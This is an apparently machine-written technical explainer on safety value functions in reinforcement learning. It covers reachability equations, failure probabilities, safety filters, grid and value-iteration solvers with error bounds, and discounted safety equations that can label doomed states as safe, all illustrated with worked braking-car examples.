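# Approximating Safety Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning and Measuring the Accuracy Lost

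## Safety values and the reasons for approximating them

A safety value function assigns a number to each situation an agent can be in, measuring how far the agent is from the point where it can no longer prevent a failure. Control engineers use these functions to keep aircraft, cars and robots from colliding. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by trial and error, use them to train agents under safety constraints. Exact values can be computed only for small problems, so almost every practical system uses an approximation, which can label a situation as safe when failure is already unavoidable.

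### States, actions, policies and values

At each step the agent is in a state s, a list of numbers that suffices to predict what can happen next. For a car these might be position, heading and speed. The agent takes an action a, such as a steering angle, and the environment moves it to a next state s′, sometimes with an element of chance. A policy π is a rule that picks an action for each state. A value function scores a state by what follows from it, and in ordinary reinforcement learning the score is the expected sum of future rewards:

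Rπ(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

Summing rewards over time suits tasks like saving fuel or collecting points, but it suits safety badly because an hour of good driving does not offset a collision at the end. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy et al., 2019) starts from this mismatch between reinforcement learning, which had in practice handled only payoffs that add up over time, and safety analysis, which concerns the worst moment.

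### The worst future margin

A safety problem starts with a failure set F, the states the agent must never enter. The safety margin g(s) is positive when the current state s is outside F and negative when it is inside. The margin is usually the distance to the edge of F, but it can include other quantities. For emergency driving, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the gap to the obstacle with a measure of the car's stability, because a car that swerves clear of the obstacle can still spin.

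The margin describes only the current state. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. In air traffic, the failure set might contain every state with two aircraft less than five miles apart. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) points out that a conflict can still follow from some states outside that set, even with the best possible control.

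The safety value closes this gap. It is the smallest margin the agent will meet from now on if it acts as safely as possible:

V(s) = max over π of min over t ≥ 0 of g(sₜ)

Suppose a car is approaching a closed level crossing, its margin is its distance to the barrier, and its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second. At 20 m/s it needs 25 m to stop, so its safety value 30 m from the barrier is 5 m. At 25 m/s it needs 39 m, so its safety value at the same spot is −9 m, although the margin is 30 m in both cases.

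The safe set consists of the states with V(s) ≥ 0, from which the agent can avoid failure forever. Dropping the maximum and evaluating a fixed policy instead gives the states that this policy keeps safe. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that these states always lie inside the full safe set and usually make up only part of it.

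Nobody has to search through whole futures to find V. The worst margin over the entire future is either the present one or the worst over the rest, and the agent's choice affects only the rest. When each action leads to one definite next state, this gives an exact recursion:

V(s) = min( g(s), max over a of V(s′) )

If the present margin is 4 and two actions lead to states with values 2 and −1, the agent takes the first, and V(s) = min(4, 2) = 2. If that action is unavailable, V(s) drops to −1, although the present margin is still 4. To solve the equation on a table of states, one sets V = g everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. After k rounds, each entry holds the best worst margin the agent can achieve over k steps. According to Hsu and colleagues, the table typically stops changing after finitely many rounds. Methods that learn from samples usually add a discount factor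 to the equation, because the undiscounted update does not reliably correct a wrong initial guess.

The disturbance d represents wind, other drivers and modelling errors. The cautious approach assumes the worst disturbance within stated bounds and replaces the inner term with max over a of min over d of V(s′). The guarantee then holds for every disturbance within those bounds, but the approach gives a rare gust the same weight as a daily one.

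### Probability of failure and summed cost

Two other quantities often go by similar names. The danger value is the probability of ever entering the failure set, or of doing so within a stated number of steps, under the policy that makes this least likely:

D(s) = min over π of P( sₜ ∈ F for some t ≥ 0 )

D(s) has its own recursion, in which it equals 1 inside the failure set and elsewhere equals the smallest expected D(s′) that any action offers. Unlike the worst-case version of V, it distinguishes a rare gust from a common one. It does not depend on how severe a failure is or how narrowly the agent escapes one. Ignoring how narrow the escape was hurts learning, since Hsu and colleagues report slow convergence when the only signal is whether a failure occurred, whereas a continuous margin also carries information from near misses. They accept probabilistic guarantees for a robot vacuum cleaner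 that may occasionally bump into something, but are much warier of them for driving, because a car can fail every time in some rare condition and still have a low overall failure rate.

The third quantity, cumulative cost, is the expected sum of future costs, where c(s) is zero outside the failure set and positive inside it:

Cπ(s) = E[ c(s₀) + γc(s₁) + γ²c(s₂) + … ]

The expected sum of costs fits ordinary reinforcement learning without any change, since a cost is a reward with the sign flipped. It is the standard safety measure in the constrained Markov decision process, where a policy must maximise reward while keeping this sum under a limit. Rao and colleagues stress that such a limit holds only on average. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, add that a limit above zero permits some violations, and that choosing the limit takes tuning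 or prior knowledge of the environment.

Five invented cases show how much the three can differ. The cost at each step is the depth in metres inside the failure set, and costs are not discounted.

| What happens | Smallest margin | Probability of failure | Expected summed cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One step, 10 m inside the failure set | −10 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten steps, each 1 m inside | −1 | 1 | 10 |
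| One chance in ten of a single step 100 m inside, otherwise 5 m clear | −100 (worst case) | 0.1 | 10 |
| No failure, closest approach 1 cm | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| No failure, closest approach 50 m | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows are equivalent under a limit on summed cost. The first and second also have the same probability of failure, and the last two rows differ only in margin. Averaging the margin in the third row would give −5.5, which matches neither possible outcome. Ganai and colleagues consider such averages of little use where the agent must never fail.

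The worst margin also ignores how often or for how long the agent fails. Ganai and colleagues point out that when an agent is already in violation, limiting only its worst violation does not push it back to safety, so it may go on committing smaller violations for ever. Minimising summed cost does push it back, because each further violation adds to the total.

With deterministic dynamics, the quantities agree on which states can be kept safe. A lemma in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the states with a non-negative worst margin are exactly those from which some policy keeps the count of violating steps at zero. The probability of failure is zero in the same states. In practice, a learned estimate of a sum or a probability is rarely exactly zero, and with any threshold above zero the quantities no longer give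 the same set of states.

### Filtering actions and constraining training

The first use of a safety value is at run time. A safety filter looks at the action that some other policy proposes, finds the safety value of the state that would follow, and replaces the action if that value falls below a threshold:

- if V(s′) ≥ threshold, the proposed action goes ahead;
- otherwise the agent takes the action with the highest V(s′).

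The threshold can be zero when the values are exact. Hsu and colleagues show that the filter then overrides only actions that would immediately take the agent out of the safe set. The task policy can ignore safety, and the filtered agent can still reach the best task performance that safety allows. The same filter can therefore be used with a planner, a learned policy or a human operator. The drawback they mention is jerky motion near the boundary of the safe set, where the filter repeatedly overrides a task policy that keeps steering outwards. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) extends the idea beyond vehicles by sketching a filter for a conversation with an AI assistant, which would amend kitchen advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user acts on it.

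The second use is during training. The designer requires the safety value to stay non-negative, or the danger value or summed cost to stay under a limit, and the learning algorithm enforces this with a penalty weight, the Lagrange multiplier. The weight grows while the policy breaks the constraint and shrinks while the policy satisfies it with room to spare. Jiang and colleagues used this method to train a collision-avoidance policy. They fitted a finite-horizon safety value to recordings of real cars in extreme manoeuvres, converted it into a cost, and constrained that cost during training. In simulation and with a real vehicle on slippery surfaces, the policy reached its goal more often than the baselines and kept larger margins.

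Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between safety filters and joint training. A filter can give strict guarantees but needs a trustworthy safety function beforehand. Joint training doesn't need that function in advance, but in its usual form it meets the constraint only on average. A designer can also combine the two by training under a constraint and then adding a filter to the finished policy.

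### Why exact computation stops early

The table method needs an entry for every combination of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million entries and six need a trillion. At four bytes per entry, these tables take up 4 megabytes and 4 terabytes. Each additional variable multiplies the size by 100, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. A coarser grid helps little. Ten points per variable would reduce the six-variable table to a million entries, but the points on a hundred-metre stretch of road would be more than ten metres apart.

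Refining the grid increases computation by more than the growth in entries, because standard solvers for continuous motion must also take shorter time steps on a finer grid. Halving the spacing in six dimensions requires 64 times as many entries and twice as many time steps. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, and Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, puts it at roughly five or six. A flying robot's position and velocity in three dimensions already take up six variables, without including its tilt or rotation.

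Faster hardware has raised the number of variables a solver can handle by less than one might hope, and Weekly and Bayen (2026) write in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* that "we only move the constants". Their solver handles a four-variable pursuit problem on a single workstation graphics card in 16 milliseconds, with 31 points per variable, or about 920,000 cells. With 51 points per variable, or about 6.8 million cells, it takes 0.22 seconds. That is just under 14 times as long, compared with the roughly 12 times expected from the number of cells and time steps. At the second run's time per cell, a trillion cells would take about nine hours, but they would need 4 terabytes of memory and the card has 20 gigabytes. With two more variables, the run would take ten years. These estimates are crude and probably too low, since they leave out the extra time steps.

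Robots that discover their surroundings as they move face a further difficulty. The obstacles define the failure set, so each table applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. Derajić points out that, strictly speaking, a robot would need a new solution after every sensor update. The new solver makes that feasible for up to four variables.

Some larger problems can be split into smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues describe decompositions that handle six- and ten-variable models of a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone), but these require dynamics with the right structure. A more general approach is to replace the table with a fitted function that has far fewer parameters, such as a neural network. Fisac and colleagues learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. With 100 points per variable, a table for 18 variables would have 10³⁶ entries.

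### False-safe and false-unsafe states

An approximation can misplace the boundary of the safe set in two directions. It can classify a state as safe although failure is already unavoidable, which makes the state false-safe, or classify a safe state as unsafe, which makes it false-unsafe. These names are clearer than "false positive" and "false negative", which swap meanings depending on whether an author counts safe or unsafe as the positive class.

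A false-safe error is worse than a false-unsafe one. If a filter lets the agent into a state it wrongly judges safe, no later action can repair the mistake, even if the approximation is perfect from then on. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which covers safety monitors for deep learning systems, also ranks the false-safe error as the most dangerous because it can end in catastrophic failure. A false-unsafe error makes the agent miss a good action, but the agent usually gets another chance at the next step.

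Wrongly rejecting safe actions usually does little harm, but it can keep a robot from doing its task. A filter that rejects all movement has no false-safe states, but the robot stands still. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) compares methods on a task in which a robot had to lift a block without knocking over obstacles. One method screened actions with a learned risk estimate. Tightening its risk limit from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the share of unfinished tasks from 4% to 70% and made the robot only marginally safer.

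Designers can choose which error to favour. In *Learning-based Adaptive Safety-Critical Control With Evolving Unsafe Regions* (2025), a weight sets how heavily training penalises classifying an unsafe sample as safe. At weights of 6.92 and above, no such errors remained among the 5,792 training samples, but more safe samples were classified as unsafe. The experimenters chose 6.92 because it was the least restrictive weight that eliminated these errors. That result covers only the training samples, and Derajić warns that good results at sampled states guarantee nothing about the states in between.

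An error also matters more when the true safety value is near zero. If an approximation overestimates the value for the car at the level crossing by one metre, a true value of 5 still gives the right label, but a true value of −0.5 becomes 0.5 and the car goes through the barrier. Even grid solutions are uncertain in a strip along the boundary between safe and unsafe states. In four-variable problems, Weekly and Bayen found that switching from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic changed the label of up to 0.1% of cells. An approximation can therefore have a small average error over all states and still label many unsafe states as safe, if its errors near zero tend to be optimistic.

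## Computing exact safety values on a small problem

Counting the false-safe states of an approximation requires a reference solution that gives the true label of every state. A formula gives exact values, but very few problems have one. For a problem with finitely many states, a solver can compute a table of values to any precision if it runs long enough. For continuous motion, the usual tool is a fine grid, whose values become exact only as the spacing shrinks to zero.

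### A car braking towards a wall

A car is at distance d from a wall and approaches it at speed v. Its brakes can take off at most 1 unit of speed per unit of time, and the safety margin is the distance, g = d. Under full braking the car stops after a time v. Its average speed until then is v/2, so it travels v²/2, and gentler braking would take it further. The safety value is therefore

V(d, v) = d − v²/2

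At d = 3 and v = 2, the car needs 2 units of distance to stop, so V = 1. At d = 1.5 and the same speed, V = −0.5, because the car would stop 0.5 units past the wall's surface if it could drive through. The boundary of the safe set is the curve d = v²/2.

A formula like this lets us test a numerical method before using it on problems that have no formula. Even the choice of time step matters. Suppose a simulation uses steps of length 1 and reduces the speed before it moves the car. Starting at speed 2, the car moves 1 unit, then 0, so it stops after 1 unit instead of 2. The doomed state (1.5, 2) then gets a value of 0.5 and counts as safe. If the simulation moves the car before reducing the speed, the stopping distance is 3, and the safe state (3, 2) gets a value of 0 instead of 1. Integrating the motion exactly within each step gives the correct distance, 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

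### Failure probabilities in a finite problem

When actions have random outcomes, the table holds danger values. Value iteration starts with 1 in the failure set and 0 everywhere else, and then repeatedly updates every entry outside the failure set:

D(s) ← min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) D(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. After k rounds each entry is the smallest achievable probability of failing within k steps. If the task lasts N steps, N rounds give the exact answer.

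When the problem has no time limit, value iteration raises the table's entries towards the true danger values but may never reach them, so an unfinished table understates the danger. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) restricts an agent's actions throughout training so that its probability of ever failing stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee needs an upper bound on the danger value in every state, but ordinary value iteration gives only a lower bound.

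Value iteration traditionally stops when no entry changes by more than a tolerance such as 10⁻⁶, but small changes may only mean that progress is slow. For example, a machine might fail with probability 3 × 10⁻⁷ at each step, shut down safely with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise keep running. Three of every four endings are failures, so the danger value is 0.75. The first round of value iteration raises the entry from 0 to 3 × 10⁻⁷. This change is below the tolerance, so the solver stops.

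Established tools have made the same mistake on less extreme problems. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm, two widely used programs for checking probabilistic systems, on a small example with a true probability of 0.75. Both returned 0.7248 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, but the output didn't show how far off either number was. According to *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, implementations used this kind of rule for years although its results can be arbitrarily wrong.

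Interval iteration fixes the stopping rule by adding a second table that starts at 1 and decreases. The true value always lies between the two tables, so the solver can stop when they are less than 2ε apart and return the midpoint, which is within ε of the true value. Before iterating, the solver uses a graph search to find the states from which the agent can avoid failure with certainty, and sets their values to 0. Without this step, the upper entry for a state where a robot can stand still forever would stay at 1, because standing still gives the equation D(s) = D(s), which any number satisfies.

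The correct answer can take a long time. Quatmann and Katoen's example needed roughly 300,000 rounds, and the slow machine above would need about 33 million. Their own method, sound value iteration, gets more out of each round. It tracks two probabilities for every state: pₖ, of having failed within k steps, and uₖ, of still being undecided after k steps, with neither failure nor certain safety reached. The ratio pₖ/(1 − uₖ) is the share of failures among the runs that have already ended. If m and M are the smallest and largest such ratios over all undecided states, then

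pₖ + uₖ·m ≤ D ≤ pₖ + uₖ·M

For the slow machine, the ratio after one round is 0.0000003/0.0000004 = 0.75. There is only one undecided state, so both bounds equal 0.75 and the calculation ends. The inequality applies to a fixed policy, and Quatmann and Katoen extend it to problems with a choice of actions. The speed-up is much smaller on real problems, averaging about 20% on their benchmarks.

### Linear programming and checkable answers

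Linear programming avoids the stopping question by treating all entries as unknowns in one optimisation problem:

maximise Σ D(s), subject to D(s) ≤ Σ P(s′ | s, a) D(s′) for every s and a

Here D is fixed at 1 in the failure set and at 0 in the states that are certainly safe. Each constraint caps an entry of D at the danger of one action, so maximising raises the entry to its lowest cap, which is the minimum in the recursion. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, prove the corresponding equivalence for the probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps. Their version also covers continuous states, where basis functions can replace the table.

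In theory, the linear programme is the better choice because it can be solved in polynomial time, whereas undiscounted value iteration can take exponentially long. But Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider linear programming inefficient in practice and use sound forms of value iteration. Hartmanns and colleagues tested ten linear programming solvers and found no single best algorithm across their benchmarks, though they recommend a sound variant of value iteration as the default. They also constructed a small family of problems on which every solver that used ordinary floating-point numbers gave wrong results.

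If all transition probabilities are fractions, so are the danger values, and a solver that works in fractions can compute them without rounding errors. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) did this with linear programming, and in its experiments one variant was faster than value iteration. But the fractions can grow very long, which slows exact methods on some larger problems.

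A separate check can also establish that a finished table is sound, whatever program produced it. If one further update raises no entry, every entry is at or above the true danger value. For the slow machine, an update slightly lowers a proposed value of 0.76, which proves that 0.76 is an upper bound, but raises 0.74, which therefore fails the check. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require their tables to pass this check for a second reason. In every state of a table that passes, at least one action leads, on average, to no more danger than the state's own entry, so the agent always has a permitted action.

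In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) built such checks into Storm for both upper and lower bounds. They found that rounding often makes the check fail, even for interval iteration. Rounding the lower table down and the upper table up helps, as does averaging each new table with the previous one. Between them, exact policy iteration (which evaluates a policy, improves it, and repeats) and the best variant of interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark cases, with bounds that differed by at most one part in a million. Problems with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than 10 million usually exceeded the 15-minute limit.

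These tables are exact only for the transition probabilities used to compute them. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, compute the largest possible set of sufficiently safe states before training starts, but only in the mode that assumes these probabilities are known. Schmid and Lygeros had to estimate the probabilities. They divided a 50-metre-square room into one-metre blocks and simulated a robot with noisy steering 1,000 times for every block and heading. Each estimated probability has a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points, which no stopping rule can remove.

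### Grid solvers for continuous motion

Real cars do not move in blocks. As the time step in the worst-margin recursion shrinks to zero, the recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

min( g(s) − V(s), max over a of ∇V(s)·f(s, a) ) = 0

Here f(s, a) is the rate at which the state changes under action a, and ∇V is the slope of V in each state variable. Their product is the rate at which V changes along the path. At every state, either the present margin is the worst on the path, or the best action keeps V constant. The braking car's V satisfies the equation. V has slope 1 in distance and −v in speed, and under braking a, distance changes at rate −v and speed at rate −a. V therefore changes at the rate −v + av, which is zero under full braking and negative otherwise. The other term, g − V = v²/2, is never negative.

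When there is no formula for V, a level-set solver stores its values at the points of a grid and estimates its slopes from the differences between neighbouring values. The solver starts from V = g and works backwards in time, as in the table method, until the values converge or it reaches the end of the chosen time horizon.

A semi-Lagrangian scheme computes V without estimating slopes. From each grid point it simulates every action for a short time, finds V where the motion ends, and applies the worst-margin recursion. The motion usually ends between grid points, so the scheme interpolates. For the braking car, with grid speeds of 0, 1, 2 and so on and a time step of 0.5, full braking from (3, 2) leads to distance 2.125 and speed 1.5, halfway between two grid speeds. Interpolating there, and repeating the update until nothing changes, gives V(3, 2) = 0.5, but the exact value is 1. With a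 speed spacing of 0.5, the motion ends exactly on grid speeds and the scheme gives 1.

Such cases are rare, and in general the error disappears only in the limit. *Computing Sound Lower and Upper Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) summarises the known guarantees. For a standard class of difference schemes, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the time step, so halving the bound requires steps a quarter as long. For semi-Lagrangian schemes, the bound is proportional to the grid spacing divided by the time step. Each step adds an interpolation error, and shorter steps mean more steps, so the bound goes to zero only if the spacing shrinks faster than the time step.

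Measured errors can be much smaller than these bounds. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) compared a solver with a formula on two-dimensional grids of 51 to 301 points per side. The computed boundary was off by about a tenth of the grid spacing on average and at most half. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (2025) also found errors below the grid spacing on a problem with position and velocity. These results are good evidence for using fine grids as references in two dimensions, though the strip of uncertain labels along the boundary still widens as the grid gets coarser.

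A grid can misclassify doomed states as safe even if every stored value is correct. If we divide the braking car's states into squares one unit wide and classify each square by the value at its centre, the square with distances and speeds between 1 and 2 counts as safe, because V = 0.375 at its centre, (1.5, 1.5). But that square also contains (1.5, 2), where V = −0.5. Tabbara and colleagues also found optimistic errors in an established level-set toolbox. In both problems they tried, the toolbox with a grid spacing of 0.3 classified some states as safe that it classified as unsafe with a spacing of 0.05.

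### Lower and upper bounds for every cell

Tabbara and colleagues replace the single value at each grid point with a lower bound L and an upper bound U that hold for every state in a cell. A cell is safe if L is positive, doomed if U is negative, and undecided otherwise.

1. **Bound the margin in each cell.** The method evaluates the margin at the centre, then subtracts and adds the most it can change between the centre and the edge. For the braking car's square with distances from 1 to 2, this gives margins from 1 to 2.

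2. **Include every cell the agent could reach.** The method simulates each action for one time step from the centre and draws a box around the end point, large enough to contain the end points from all other states in the cell. Every cell c′ that the box touches counts as a possible successor. The lower bound assumes the worst successor and the upper bound the best:

   L(c) = min( lowest g in c, max over a of min over c′ of L(c′) )

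   U(c) = min( highest g in c, max over a of max over c′ of U(c′) )

3. **Correct for early stopping.** Both tables start at their margin bounds and can only fall. An unfinished upper table is therefore still a valid upper bound, but an unfinished lower table may be too high. With a discount factor γ, if the largest fall in the last round was δ, the next round can lower an entry by at most γδ, the one after by γ²δ, and so on. The method subtracts the sum of all these possible falls, γδ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.96 and δ = 0.001 the correction is 0.024.

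4. **Split the undecided cells.** The method halves each one along its longest side and recomputes the bounds, until every cell has a label or has reached a minimum size. Any cell still undecided then counts as unsafe.

In the braking car example, the bounds tighten as the squares shrink. With squares one unit wide, a time step of 1 and full braking, a car that starts in the square with distances and speeds between 1 and 2 has a distance between −0.5 and 1.5 after one step. That range spans three squares. Following the worst square at each step gives L = −2, and following the best gives U = 2. The true values in the starting square run from −1 to 1.5, so the bounds are correct, but they don't establish that the square is safe or that it is doomed. With squares an eighth of a unit wide, the square containing (3, 2) is safe because L = 0.875, and the square containing (1.5, 2) is doomed because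 U = −0.25.

The correction in step 3 does not work when the only goal is to avoid failure. Discounting gives margins in the distant future almost no weight, so every safe state has a discounted value of zero. Subtracting the correction then makes safe states look unsafe. Tabbara and colleagues therefore set γ = 1 for such problems and update the lower table until it stops changing. This takes finitely many rounds, because each entry can only fall and always equals one of the finitely many margin bounds. Discounting still works in reach-avoid problems, where the agent must also reach a target, because success then depends on a finite stretch of the path.

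### Two case studies

Both case studies are reach-avoid problems with three state variables. In the first, a car drives at a constant speed of 1 and can only steer. It must reach a circular target of radius 0.5 without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1.3, whose centre is 2.5 from the target's centre. Tabbara and colleagues ran their method without splitting cells and compared it with the level-set toolbox and ROCS 2.0, which labels states but computes no values. The grid setting in the table is the cell size for their method and the toolbox, and the smallest permitted cell size for ROCS.

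| Method | Grid setting | Runtime in seconds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell bounds, γ = 1 | 0.025 | 2,529 | Guaranteed bounds on values |
| Cell bounds, γ = 0.96 | 0.025 | 6,105 | Guaranteed bounds on values |
| Level-set toolbox | 0.025 | 8,046 | Values without a guarantee |
| ROCS 2.0 | 0.025 | 13.4 | Guaranteed labels only |
| ROCS 2.0 | 0.005 | 11,941 | Guaranteed labels only |

The undiscounted cell bounds certified more states than either ROCS run, and the discounted run gave similar results. The runtimes are only roughly comparable because the three programs use different programming languages, and the toolbox solves a continuous-time problem over 25 seconds, whereas the other two use discrete time and an unlimited horizon. If one needs only labels, a somewhat smaller certified set computed in 13.4 seconds may be preferable.

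The second case study involves two aircraft, described by their relative position and heading. One of them steers to keep the other outside a circle of radius 1 while reaching a target region. Tabbara and colleagues started with cells of size 0.1 and ran ten rounds of splitting, compared with 0.15 and fourteen rounds for the car. In both problems the certified regions grew each round, and the remaining undecided cells were much smaller than most of the decided ones. The time per round rose almost in proportion to the number of cells, which grew exponentially. In another run, on avoidance alone, with γ = 1 and six rounds of splitting, the method decided most of the states.

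The guarantees in these experiments are stronger for safe labels than for doomed ones. The car can steer at any rate between −1 and 1, but the calculation included only −1, 0 and 1, and only five rates for the aircraft. Safe labels remain correct when more actions are available, but a state labeled doomed could turn out to be safe. Tabbara and colleagues claim the doomed label only when the calculation covers every available action. The bounds also apply only to the margin at sampling times 0.3 seconds apart, so the car could cut about 0.02 into the edge of the obstacle between samples without being detected.

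## Changing the safety equation so that it can be learned

Grid solvers give out at about six state variables. Beyond that, most researchers turn to reinforcement learning, which estimates values from sampled steps. After each step from s to s′, the learner computes a target from the right-hand side of the safety equation and moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(target − V(s))

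The learning rate α is a small number such as 0.001. The procedure is reliable only if repeated updates remove errors in the starting estimates, which the exact safety equation does not guarantee. Researchers have changed the equation in at least six ways to avoid this problem. Four of these changes can make doomed states look safe even when the learning is perfect.

### Why the exact equation has many solutions

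The exact equation is V(s) = min( g(s), max over a of V(s′) ). Suppose a parked car has a margin of 5 and can only stay where it is, so its next state is its current state. The equation becomes V = min(5, V), and every number up to 5 solves it, although the true value is 5. An estimate that starts at 100 drops to 5 after one update, but one that starts at −3 stays at −3.

An update is a contraction if, applied to any two tables, it multiplies the largest difference between them by at most a fixed factor below 1. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting table. The exact safety update never increases this difference but can leave it unchanged, so it is not a contraction. For the parked car, estimates of −3 and −10 stay 7 apart for ever. More generally, *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu,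 Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) shows that the update changes nothing if every entry of a table holds the same number and that number is below every margin.

The spurious solutions can only underestimate how safe a state is. If a table solves the equation, some action leads from s to a state whose entry is at least V(s), another leads from there to a state whose entry is at least as high, and so on. No margin along this path is below V(s), so the agent can maintain a margin of V(s), and the true value is at least V(s). A table that solves the exact equation therefore never assigns a safe value to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

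The table method finds the true solution because it starts from V = g, which is never below the true values. A learner's estimates can fall below the true values at any point in training, because of sampling noise or because a neural network generalizes from similar states. If two safe states lead only to each other, their low estimates then keep each other low. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe such self-reinforcing errors and start their networks at very safe values everywhere to prevent them.

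### Mixing in the present margin

Fisac and colleagues made the update a contraction by averaging the exact target with the present margin:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·min( g(s), max over a of V(s′) )

This works because each update brings any two tables closer together. If two tables differ by at most 10, choosing the best action cannot widen the difference, and neither can taking the minimum with the same margin. With γ = 0.9, multiplying by γ cuts the difference to at most 9, and adding the same (1 − γ)·g(s) to both tables leaves it unchanged. For the parked car, an estimate that starts at −10 now moves to −8.5, then −7.15, and converges to 5.

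We can read γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, it ends immediately and the current margin g(s) counts as the result. This makes the values optimistic, because the episode may end before a coming failure occurs. If we substitute the true values into the right-hand side, the minimum equals V(s), and averaging it with g(s) cannot lower it, because g(s) is never below V(s). Further updates can't lower it either, so the solution is at or above the true value everywhere. Safe states therefore keep their label, and the only possible labelling error is to mark an unsafe state as safe.

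A countdown shows how large these errors get. Suppose the agent is on a path it cannot leave, where the margin falls by 1 at every step until it reaches 0 and then stays at −1 for ever. The true safety value is −1 at every point on the path. With γ = 0.9, working backwards from the failure gives:

- margin 0: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.90
- margin 1: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.90) = −0.71
- margin 2: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.71) = −0.44
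- margin 3: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (−0.44) = −0.10
- margin 4: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−0.10) = +0.31

The state with margin 4 is five steps from a certain failure, but the equation classifies it as safe. The failure has a weight of only 0.9⁵ = 0.59 in the state's value, and the positive margins along the way outweigh it.

Moving γ closer to 1 postpones the error, but at a poor exchange rate:

| γ | Smallest margin at which a doomed state gets a positive value | Rounds that guarantee cutting an initial error to 1% |
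| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 4 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 13 | about 460 |
| 0.999 | 44 | about 4,600 |
| 0.9999 | 141 | about 46,000 |

Each row takes ten times as many rounds as the row above it but recognises failures only about three times as far ahead. A γ close to 1 can also magnify errors from other sources by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ).

The value also depends on how negative the margin is in the failure set. If that margin were −10 instead of −1, the value at γ = 0.9 would stay negative up to margin 8 and reach zero at margin 9. Designers can choose this number freely, since the label depends only on its sign, so making it more negative is an easy partial remedy.

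Interpreting γ as the probability of continuing is exact for the countdown, but on some other paths it understates how optimistic the equation is. Suppose the margin is 0, then 5, then −5 at every later step, and γ = 0.5. The worst margin, averaged over all the random stopping times, is −1.25. The equation gives 0 because it averages the later margins before comparing them with the present one, so the 5 offsets the later −5.

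Researchers usually raise γ during training, so that early learning is fast and the final values are less biased. Chen and colleagues raise it from 0.9 to 0.99 when they use this equation as a baseline. Fisac and colleagues checked values learned this way against formulas and numerical solutions. Rao and colleagues still build on the equation in their 2026 method, but they equate the states with non-negative values with a policy's safe set only in the limit as γ approaches 1.

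### Discounting each margin by its delay

It may seem more natural to discount each future margin by how far away it is, and take the minimum of γᵗg(sₜ) over all times t. The trouble is that discounting shrinks positive margins. With γ = 0.99, a margin of 5 a hundred steps away counts as 1.83, so it looks more dangerous than a present margin of 4. Akametalu and colleagues noticed this in the work that led up to the 2019 equation. They subtract an upper limit L on all margins before discounting and add it back afterwards:

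V(s) = L + min( g(s) − L, γ·max over a of (V(s′) − L) )

Every number that γ multiplies is now zero or negative, so each step of delay moves the value up towards L, the safest possible margin. The equation is a contraction and, like the 2019 version, overestimates safety. Its overestimate is larger on the countdown. With L = 20 and γ = 0.99, the doomed state with margin 4 gets 20 − 21 × 0.99⁵ = +0.03, compared with −0.85 under the 2019 equation. The bias grows with L, which must be at least as large as the largest margin in the problem.

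A higher threshold can compensate if the worst moment is known to come within N steps. Every doomed state then has a value of at most L(1 − γᴺ), which is 0.98 for N = 5 in this example, so rejecting all states with values up to 0.98 catches every doomed state, along with some safe ones. States with values at or below zero are certainly doomed, and those above 0.98 are certainly safe, but Akametalu and colleagues stress that no single level of the discounted value matches the true boundary between safe and doomed states.

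In return, the solver can start from any table of values. On a problem with position and velocity, Akametalu and colleagues ran it once from the margins and once from all zeros, and the final tables differed by at most 0.0003. The solver can therefore start from the solution for a similar system or a coarser grid.

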